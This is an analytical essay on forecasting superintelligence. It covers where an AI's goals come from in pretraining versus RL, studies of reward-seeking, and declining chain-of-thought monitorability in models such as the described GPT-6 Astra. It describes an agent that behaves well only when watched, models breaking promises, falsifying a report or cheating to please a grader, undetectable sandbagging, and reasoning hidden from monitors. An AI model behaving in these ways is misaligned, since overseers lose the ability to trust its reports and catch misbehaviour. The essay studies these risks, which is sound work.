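If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous systems will need large clusters. A rule about large clusters would cover them, but would miss later systems unless regulators kept lowering the threshold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2026) estimates that the training compute needed for an existing capability will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20 a year, a capability that only a giant data centre can produce today would need a thousandth of the compute in about two years and four months. This would take about ten years at 2 a year and about sixteen months at 200. The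 rule provides extra time in every case, but nobody knows whether that is closer to one year or ten.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the history of language models as moderate evidence that restricting research on algorithms instead of chips, as some people prefer, wouldn't work. Many past innovations became more valuable as computing power grew, so developers with more chips would get more out of ideas they already had. For a successor of Byrnes's kind, though, limits on chips would do little, because the dangerous part would be an idea that could be described in a paper.

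## Trace predicted goals to their source in training

The speed of a takeoff would matter much less if everyone were sure that the resulting AI would share human goals. Forecasts of the AI's goals differ widely, and much of the disagreement is about where its competence comes from. An AI that carries out a clever plan must have some way of choosing each step, because random steps almost never add up to a plan. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that for today's language models, 99% of the explanation for each choice is that a person would do the same in similar circumstances. For brain-like AGI, he argues, 99% of the explanation is that the step belongs to a plan that past rewards have led the system to want to carry out.

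A forecaster who predicts that a superintelligence will be kind, honest or ruthless should be able to say which part of its training would make it so.

### From an observed word to a produced one

Suppose a training text contains "the opposite of hot is cold", and the network has processed everything up to "is". It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with

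pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say "warm" gets a probability of 0.5 and "cold" gets 0.2. The training program then looks at the word that actually comes next. It adjusts the weights to push the observed token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's score down in proportion to its own p. Here the push is +0.8 for "cold" and −0.5 for "warm". After many such adjustments, "cold" is the likeliest word in this context and in similar ones.

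When somebody uses the model, the network computes the same kind of list. A program draws a token from it, adds the token to the text and runs the network again. No step checks whether "cold" would be a good thing to write. The probability the network learned for seeing a word has become the probability of producing it.

Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Predicting what someone else will say means predicting sounds, while speaking means sending commands to one's own mouth, and no simple rule converts one into the other. A pretrained network can imitate without wanting to, but people, in his account, copy each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, but may be put off if they see a person they despise do it.

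### An agent that searches for reward

An RL agent with a world model chooses differently. In simplified form, it picks the action

a* = argmaxₐ E[ r + γV(s′) | s, a ]

For each action a the agent could take in situation s, the world model predicts the next situation, s′. The agent adds the expected reward r to the critic's estimate V(s′) of later rewards, discounted by γ, and takes the action with the highest total.

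Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is standing in a queue for ice cream. An agent of this kind can watch him and learn what he wants, that standing there gets him ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. Learning this doesn't make it want to queue. It will queue only if it already values ice cream and queueing is the best way to get some.

Suppose the ice cream is worth 10 points to the agent, which loses 1 point for each minute it waits and 6 if somebody complains angrily. Waiting five minutes leaves it with 5 points. Pushing in leaves it with 4 if somebody is there to complain and 10 if nobody is. The agent therefore queues when people are watching and pushes in when they aren't. A language model asked to write what happens next would probably have the customer wait in both cases, because most customers do. Anyone who saw only the cases where people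 were watching couldn't tell the two systems apart.

In Byrnes's account, people also learn from reward, yet most of them queue even when they could get away with pushing in. He attributes this to innate social drives, which make fitting in and following norms rewarding in themselves. A brain-like AGI would have such drives only if programmers wrote them into its reward function, and nobody knows how to do that.

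The reward function doesn't fully determine an agent's goals either. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin at the end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. So even someone who knew a future RL agent's reward function would be unsure what it would end up pursuing. But that uncertainty is no reason to expect the agent to pursue what people want.

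### What comes along with imitation

Byrnes's central claim is that a model trained to imitate people also acquires human-like desires and habits, because these underlie the behaviour it learns to produce. People who write something kind on the internet usually aren't preparing to betray the reader, so a model that learns from such text mostly learns kindness that lasts when circumstances change.

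He sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, including incoherent and grumpy behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removes most of the third kind. It can't separate the first two, because they look the same to the people ranking the answers, so their ratio stays roughly what it was after pretraining.

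RLVR is different because it rewards whatever passes the check. Byrnes expects it to increase the share of treacherous behaviour, and points to reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He doesn't know how large the effect has to be. Some early training tasks had bugs that let a model succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those bugs. Brain-like AGI would have no imitated kindness for later training to preserve or erode.

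Byrnes names several gaps in the argument himself. Language models don't always generalise as people would. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats in 2023. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, which is a poor record of how people behave. He also says that the whole rule of thumb might fail if developers scale RLVR up far enough, in which case people should worry more.

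### The proof example in bits

To explain the 99% figure, Byrnes gives a "somewhat-made-up example" in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. He guesses the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training. Raising a probability from p to q takes log₂(q/p) bits, so each doubling takes one bit.

| Stage | Chance before | Chance after | Bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
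| RL from human or AI feedback | 0.1% | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 1% | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining accounts for 95% of the bits by his numbers. The difference from 99% points to a problem with the measure, though the difference itself isn't important because all the inputs are guesses.

Pretraining's share depends heavily on the length of the proof. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about one chance in 10⁵ of producing any given token, so a starting chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to a proof of only ten tokens. For a proof of fifty tokens, the starting chance would be 10⁻²⁵⁰. If the later chances stayed the same, pretraining's share would be 99.0% for fifty tokens and 99.95% for a thousand, though RL would contribute the same number of bits in each case. Most of pretraining's bits rule out gibberish, and a model could gain a large majority of them by learning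 what mathematical prose looks like, without learning to prove anything.

The measure also ignores how useful each bit is. A model that finds the proof one time in a thousand is of little use to someone who can't check its answers, but one that finds it 30% of the time may be worth paying for. Small gains compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and RL raises the success rate on each from 90% to 99%, RL contributes only 0.14 bits per step, but the chance of completing the task rises from about 0.003% to 37%.

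Bits of competence don't measure motives, which is their most important limitation for forecasting goals. The two later stages together multiply the chance of a correct proof by 300. If they strengthened a motive by the same factor, one that lies behind one in 300 of a pretrained model's actions could end up behind most of them. So even if pretraining supplies 95% or 99% of a model's competence, its goals could come mainly from RL.

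### How much RLVR adds

The guesses in the table can at least give way to measurements of what RLVR does. It uses the same kind of weight adjustment as pretraining, but on text that the model writes itself. A common form has the model write a group of answers to one problem, and changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to

R − R̄

where R is that answer's score and R̄ is the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, the difference is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing. With Byrnes's numbers, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. At 10⁻⁵⁰ it would never have one. RLVR as developers use it therefore needs pretraining to find at least some correct answers first.

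Researchers disagree about whether it then adds new abilities or makes the model use old ones more reliably. Their usual test is to give a model k attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model whose chance is p on each attempt solves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which for p = 1% and k = 256 is about 92%. If a base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get many attempts, it could already find most of the solutions.

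*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. RLVR raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%, a gain of slightly less than one bit. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%.

They also ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL-trained model's token. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35%.

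These results partly support Byrnes. But changing 4% of the tokens changed the answers substantially, because everything afterwards builds on those tokens, and the mixed answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the effect with simple rules. The RL-trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, its success rate fell to 4.5%. RL had apparently taught the model which word to write at a particular point in a particular argument. Zhang and colleagues add that testing a finite number of attempts can't identify every solution a model could find.

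Zhang and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on one of the papers Byrnes cites for his view. That paper found that a base model could nearly match its RL-trained version if a program sampled more heavily from the answers the base model already preferred. In their tests, this sampling method recovered about 18% to 27% of the gain from RL on an easier set of problems and brought no consistent improvement on AIME.

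Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single dominant direction of change in the weights accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This fits Byrnes's impression that RL alters the weights much less than pretraining does. But a simple change to the weights can still affect almost everything a model does.

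Chess offers better evidence that RL can produce new abilities. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL on puzzles with a single best move. Using chess let them see the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on the hard puzzles, which helps explain why the models improved on single attempts but did not consistently improve when given 16 attempts.

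Even here, pretraining mattered a great deal. How well a model predicted human games was an excellent guide to how well it would play after a given amount of RL. But the best split of computing power between pretraining and RL shifted as the budget grew, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest of the four models compared.

RL only selected a move that the model already made with a probability of 4%, but repeated selection can greatly change what a model does. Once a rare move becomes common, the model regularly reaches positions that it hardly ever saw before, and can discover moves there. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play this way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It attributes the limits of ordinary RLVR to models failing every attempt at the problems that most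 need new reasoning, and argues that a suitable curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can extend those limits.

So Byrnes's description seems about right for small models with a modest amount of RL. It is less certain to hold for the best commercial models, whose developers may now use as much computing power for the later stages of training as for pretraining. None of these experiments was on that scale, and none measured what the models were trying to do.

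### Does RL teach a model to please its grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed that question directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in an RL run without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it expects its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. This is normally hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to help behaves like one whose goal is a high score as long as the grader rewards helping.

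Their solution was to separate the two by changing what the models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described the grader as favouring one habit and some other authority as favouring the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and R₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

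ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

It is positive if the model sides with the grader. The documents must also include the opposing authority's preference, because if they mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might conclude that users shared it and adopt it for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most cases, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers then made 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 version, covering three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests.

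Averaged over these tests, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on, though the rise was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that required it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68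 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which a model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

This is the strongest evidence so far that RL can change a language model's goals, even if most of its competence comes from imitation. The late version still kept its promise nine times out of ten when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so its honesty depended on the grader. Someone who saw it only under such a grader could easily have mistaken it for a reliably honest model.

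Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the settings they tested. Another limit is that their models had no safety training, unlike the versions that companies release. The researchers doubt that such training would fully solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets the same score as a well-meaning one, so training would not correct it.

Results on other models are mixed. Two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests were more sensitive to the grader than the originals, with the average gap rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. This was a project for a training course, so it deserves less weight than the original study, but Olmo is a good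 model to test because its developers published versions from before and after RL. Olmo may have had too little RL, or too few tasks in which thinking about the grader helped. RLVR doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking automatically.

The variety of training tasks may explain part of the difference. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 100 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can help in only 10 rounds, but the general strategy can still help in all 1,000.

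In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. This is a problem for developers, who have good reason to want diverse training because it also helps a model handle unfamiliar problems. But a disposition to do what the user intends also works across many tasks, and whether reward-seeking displaces it depends on how often the two earn different scores. Such arguments are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that would let researchers test them by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

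### Are imitators safe?

All this concerns models trained with RL. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI which only imitates people would probably be safe, however advanced it was. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a person, so the better the training works, the less likely such a catastrophe becomes.

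They then answer six objections, most of which involve part of the imitator taking over the whole. One comes from a 2008 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. To predict people well, a system must decide what to pay attention to. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world. So the part that directs attention might try to seize control.

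Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has no reason to think it can affect the world. Each of its past choices influenced only a computation that ended when the prediction came out. It could believe that its choices also change things outside the computer, but it has never observed this, and the simpler belief that they affect only the computation explains its experience equally well. The system may know a great deal about the Earth because it needs to predict people, but that knowledge doesn't include what would happen to the Earth if it directed its attention differently.

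Another objection is that the predictor might come to suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Paul Christiano considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that a theory with such beings is more complicated than the same theory without them, so a good predictor should prefer the simpler one.

These replies are fairly persuasive about a system that only predicts. They apply poorly to a language model trained with RL on tasks such as browsing the web or running programs, because its outputs often changed something outside it during training. Such a model is also no longer purely an imitator, so the original argument doesn't cover it.

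It is also not obvious that a pure imitator could be superintelligent. A perfect imitation of a person would be about as intelligent as that person. A million such imitations running at a hundred times human speed might qualify, but no human has ever been in their position. The fact that humans have never taken control of the world would then be weaker evidence that the imitations wouldn't, since humans have never had the means. The observation that few people want everyone to die would still apply.

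Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues against describing GPTs as imitators. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, which can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a network reading from left to right has to factorise each number to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper reports a result that has already been observed, while the network has to predict the result before reading it. Pretraining can therefore reward abilities that no writer had, and a network with such abilities needn't work like a human mind.

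Byrnes knows this objection and rejects it as too pessimistic. The objection does show that human-like text doesn't prove human-like thinking, but it doesn't show that the network has goals of its own, or that a program drawing tokens from its predictions would behave in a way that isn't human-like. It applies more strongly to future models, because as a network gets better at prediction, more of its ability will exceed that of the people who wrote its training text.

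### Can human-like goals survive RL?

Superintelligence might also come from a language model that has gone through far more RL than today's models have. Byrnes expects such a model to become a ruthless consequentialist, but a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued on the optimists' behalf that it might keep the human-like goals it started with. People also plan and pursue outcomes, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. If a language model has picked up similar instincts through imitation, perhaps it could use them to judge its new ideas and actions as it learned.

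RL offers a possible mechanism for this, since it can reinforce only what the model does. If a model tackles a problem honestly and succeeds, training strengthens the honest approach, and perhaps the motive behind it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related point. A model that never acts on a certain motive gives the reward function no chance to evaluate it, so developers could influence the outcome through what the model tries during training as well as through what they reward. (By "motivations" the essay means high-level features inside the network that help it simulate a character. It makes no claim about feelings.)

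A head start for good motives might then matter a lot. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how a model's state before heavy RL affects what RL does to it. One effect is a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which what is already common has an advantage.

But a head start isn't enough if cheating succeeds more often. Suppose a model starts out honest in 95% of its attempts and cheats in 5%. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and dishonest ones 50%. Each round of training multiplies the two in proportion to their success, so the ratio of cheating to honesty grows by a quarter per round, and after 14 rounds cheating is more common than honesty. If developers fix the tasks so that cheating succeeds only 30% of the time, it dies out instead. Real training is far messier, but the example shows why both sides can point to the same mechanism.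 Much depends on whether developers can keep dishonesty from being rewarded on tasks too difficult for them to check properly. The commenter who presented the optimists' case still expects that in practice developers would probably create ruthless consequentialists by accident unless they "really knew what they were doing" or got very lucky.

Only a system that has first learned to imitate people gets this kind of head start. A brain-like AGI could read any number of stories about kindness and understand them fully, but in Byrnes's account it would learn from them what it learned from watching Ahmed in the queue: what someone else did and what happened next.

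## Check whether its reasoning can be read and its tests stay valid

Uncertainty about an AI's goals would be less dangerous if people could read its reasoning and rely on the tests they ran before releasing it. Both are partly possible with today's language models, and many forecasts assume they will stay possible. But each depends on a design feature that a developer could remove and still have a language model. People can read some of a model's reasoning because the model has to write it down, and test results stay relevant because the weights don't change afterwards.

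### Why a language model has to write things down

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens, but not those of the layers above it. If each clue in a treasure hunt gives the location of the next, and one layer can follow one clue, a network with 100 layers can follow at most 100 clues before it produces a token. The network might find a shortcut for some problems, but not for all of them.

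Writing gets around this limit. Once the model has written "clue 100 leads to the old mill", those words enter the network at the bottom and all 100 layers are available again. If a network has L layers and writes n tokens, its longest chain of dependent steps is roughly

L × n

instead of just L. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information in a transformer has no other way to get from later layers back to earlier ones. The chain of thought therefore works as a kind of working memory, and any long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through it.

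This explains why the model has to write something, but not why people can read it. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think pretraining makes this unlikely at present, because a model that has learned from human text tends to use words as people do. RL can weaken this tendency, as it seems to have done in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning.

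So people can read a model's reasoning only if the model keeps writing it down and the writing stays intelligible. Someone who is 90% sure that people will be able to read a superintelligence's reasoning, and who thinks these two conditions are equally likely to hold, must be about 95% sure of each, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

Models also tend to write out a lot of their reasoning even when they don't need to. This helps monitors (automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious), but Korbak and colleagues consider the tendency less dependable than a need to write the reasoning out. They add that even on a hard problem, the reasoning that matters most for safety might not appear in the text.

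Reasoning that is only partly readable is still very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

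### What recurrent depth changes

A network with recurrent depth, or "looped transformer", sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If the block contains k of the network's L layers and runs r times, the number of steps per token is

(L − k) + r × k

Suppose a network has 100 layers, 40 of them in the block, and has to solve a problem that takes 18,000 dependent steps.

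| Design | Steps per token | Tokens the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 100 | 180 |
| Block runs 3 times | 180 | 100 |
| Block runs 50 times | 2,060 | 9 |

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. With three passes, it has to write most of the steps it would write without looping, but with fifty it needs hardly any text. The steps it doesn't write exist only as lists of numbers inside the network, which researchers call "neuralese". These lists may hold far more information than the text could, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state can consist of thousands of numbers.

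Companies have good commercial reasons to use loops. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Loops also hide part of the model's reasoning, which makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on it.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning "fragile" in July 2025. They worried that developers might scale up RL that rewards only the final answer, which gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning legible. They also worried about training that rewards reasoning for looking good, and about new architectures that reason in internal states. They asked developers to measure monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and especially whether it is misbehaving. They also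 asked developers to publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The paper had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that they included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and that the EU's code of practice now has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

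On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

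Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023 and couldn't reason far without writing out its steps, so on that measure Astra is much closer to the three-pass network in the table than to the fifty-pass one. Hashim noted that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited its use of recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. Astra therefore probably contains some recurrence, but the only evidence of how much is these reports and Pachocki's approximate figure.

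Several of the critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. If a leading company profits from using loops a little, others may use them more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki said he expected monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

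OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even a monitor with access to everything, including the model's actions, did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

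OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. High controllability is bad news for a monitor, because it suggests that the text may not be a natural by-product of the model's reasoning. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models succeeded this often:

| Model | Successful control |
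|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes. This figure, called a time horizon, was roughly ten times that of earlier GPT models. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the figure too high.

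Some of OpenAI's results were more reassuring. When the company gave Astra extra mathematics problems hard enough to need written steps, a monitor told to look for such work always found it. This fits the working-memory argument, which predicts that a problem too long for the network's depth will leave a trace in the text. However, fewer problems are now too long for the network to solve without writing out steps.

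### Was the architecture to blame?

OpenAI does not think changes in architecture caused the drop in monitorability. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, attributed it to the model's greater intelligence. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, reaches a similar view about Astra's shorter chains of thought. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he reasons that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less often, so it needs to write out less reasoning. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the related model Sol to do about as well, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

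That is a good explanation of why the text got shorter, but it doesn't fully explain the drop in monitorability. If Astra merely made fewer false starts, a monitor should do about as well on a given length of its text as on the same length of Sol's, but it mostly did worse on Astra's. Astra seems to do more unwritten reasoning between written steps.

Loops would have that effect, but so would better use of the same layers. Pachocki's figure suggests that loops explain only part of the increase. If the time horizon for unwritten mathematics grew in proportion to depth, doubling the depth would double the horizon, and a tenfold increase would need another cause. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the horizon depends on depth, so this is only a rough argument. The company could settle much of the question by publishing a comparison between Astra and a version without loops.

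Who is right matters less for forecasting superintelligence, because either way a leading model's reasoning became noticeably harder to read within deep learning, between one version of a commercial language model and the next. If the loops were responsible, a modest change of architecture was enough to cause this, and if OpenAI is right, it happened without the need for even that change.

### Ordinary scaling pushes the same way

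In November, OpenAI published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which covers pretraining, architecture, RL and training on model-generated data. As proxies for monitorability, the researchers used how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes, the same two properties that had attracted attention in Astra. They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over the chain of thought it writes. They call the proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

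The finding about pretraining is the most troubling, because of how the researchers measured "better". They used perplexity, which is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) )

for a text of T tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The sum in the formula is the quantity that pretraining maximises, so lowering perplexity is simply what pretraining does. A developer can't decline this cause of unwritten reasoning in the way that it could decline to use loops, except by stopping the improvement of its base models.

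A plausible reason for the link is that human writing often gives conclusions without the working, and learning to predict them trains a network to reason silently. Suppose a training text reads "The train leaves at 14:35 and takes 3 hours and 48 minutes, so it arrives at 18:23". The writer may have done the sum on paper, but the text doesn't show it. To give "18:23" a high probability, the network has to do the sum within its layers.

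draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, brings together evidence from several sources that lower perplexity in a base model goes with more unwritten ability in the finished one, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. The evidence is a strong correlation. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data, size and later training, so perplexity may get some credit that belongs to other changes. But when the correlation, OpenAI's study and a plausible mechanism all point the same way, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the trend to stop by itself.

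The evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with more time to think. OpenAI took this as good news. Six months later Astra could control its chain of thought most of the time, and by November RL was listed among the things that can increase control. Both findings may be right, since different RL tasks could have opposite effects. But anyone who had extrapolated from the March result would have been badly wrong by September, even about OpenAI's own next models.

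Developers might be able to push back. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training objective that made models easier to monitor in several settings, including models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper separates three ways in which monitoring can fail: the relevant information may be missing from the text, it may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may simply misread it. The first is the most serious, because no improvement in the monitor can fix it. One way to write the amount of useful information is

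I = H(B | X) − H(B | X, C)

where X is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, B is the model's behaviour, and H measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about that behaviour. If the prompt leaves even odds on whether the model will cheat, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the chain of thought always leaves the observer 90% sure one way or the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the text was worth 0.53. If the model does the relevant reasoning silently and writes nothing that bears on it, the text is worth nothing.

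Training for monitorability would aim to keep that number high even when the model could do without writing out its reasoning. Nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training, or as models get better at reasoning without writing. This approach is the best reason for optimism so far, but there is much less evidence for it than for the trend it has to overcome.

The people who follow this most closely don't seem to expect an easy recovery. Jordan Taylor, Max Heitmann and colleagues at the AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the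 institute had anticipated. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is steadily diminishing. The company has said it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, but Gizmodo points out that it didn't explain how it would define that limit.

So a 90% forecast that people will be able to read a superintelligent language model's reasoning looks too confident, even for someone who is sure that language models will reach superintelligence. Such a model would presumably need far lower perplexity and far more RL than Astra had. Anyone making this forecast now needs a reason to expect that developers will try to keep the reasoning readable and will succeed.

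### Tests of a system that keeps learning

Readable reasoning also helps people judge whether a test result is valid. Korbak and colleagues mention that evaluators have read chains of thought and found that a model had memorised the answers, failed because of a bug, or detected that it was being tested. With less reasoning to read, evaluators will miss more of these problems. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it probably couldn't reliably detect the model deliberately doing badly on a test.

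Even if a test is sound, its result may not hold a month later if the system has changed. If a model with fixed weights passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand trials of that kind. Because the weights don't change, that figure will still be correct next year as long as people use the model in similar situations. They often don't, which is a familiar weakness of testing.

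Steven Byrnes points out that this isn't true of a system that learns continually. Each experience changes the subject of the experiment, so the system that people rely on in June isn't quite the one that passed the test in January. His brain-like AGI would never have a finished version to test. A small daily change can add up. If each day of learning has a one in a thousand chance of giving the system some dangerous skill or habit, the chance that it acquires one within a year is

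1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

The daily rate is invented, and a real system might become safer as it learns. But the calculation shows why an excellent test result on the first day wouldn't be enough.

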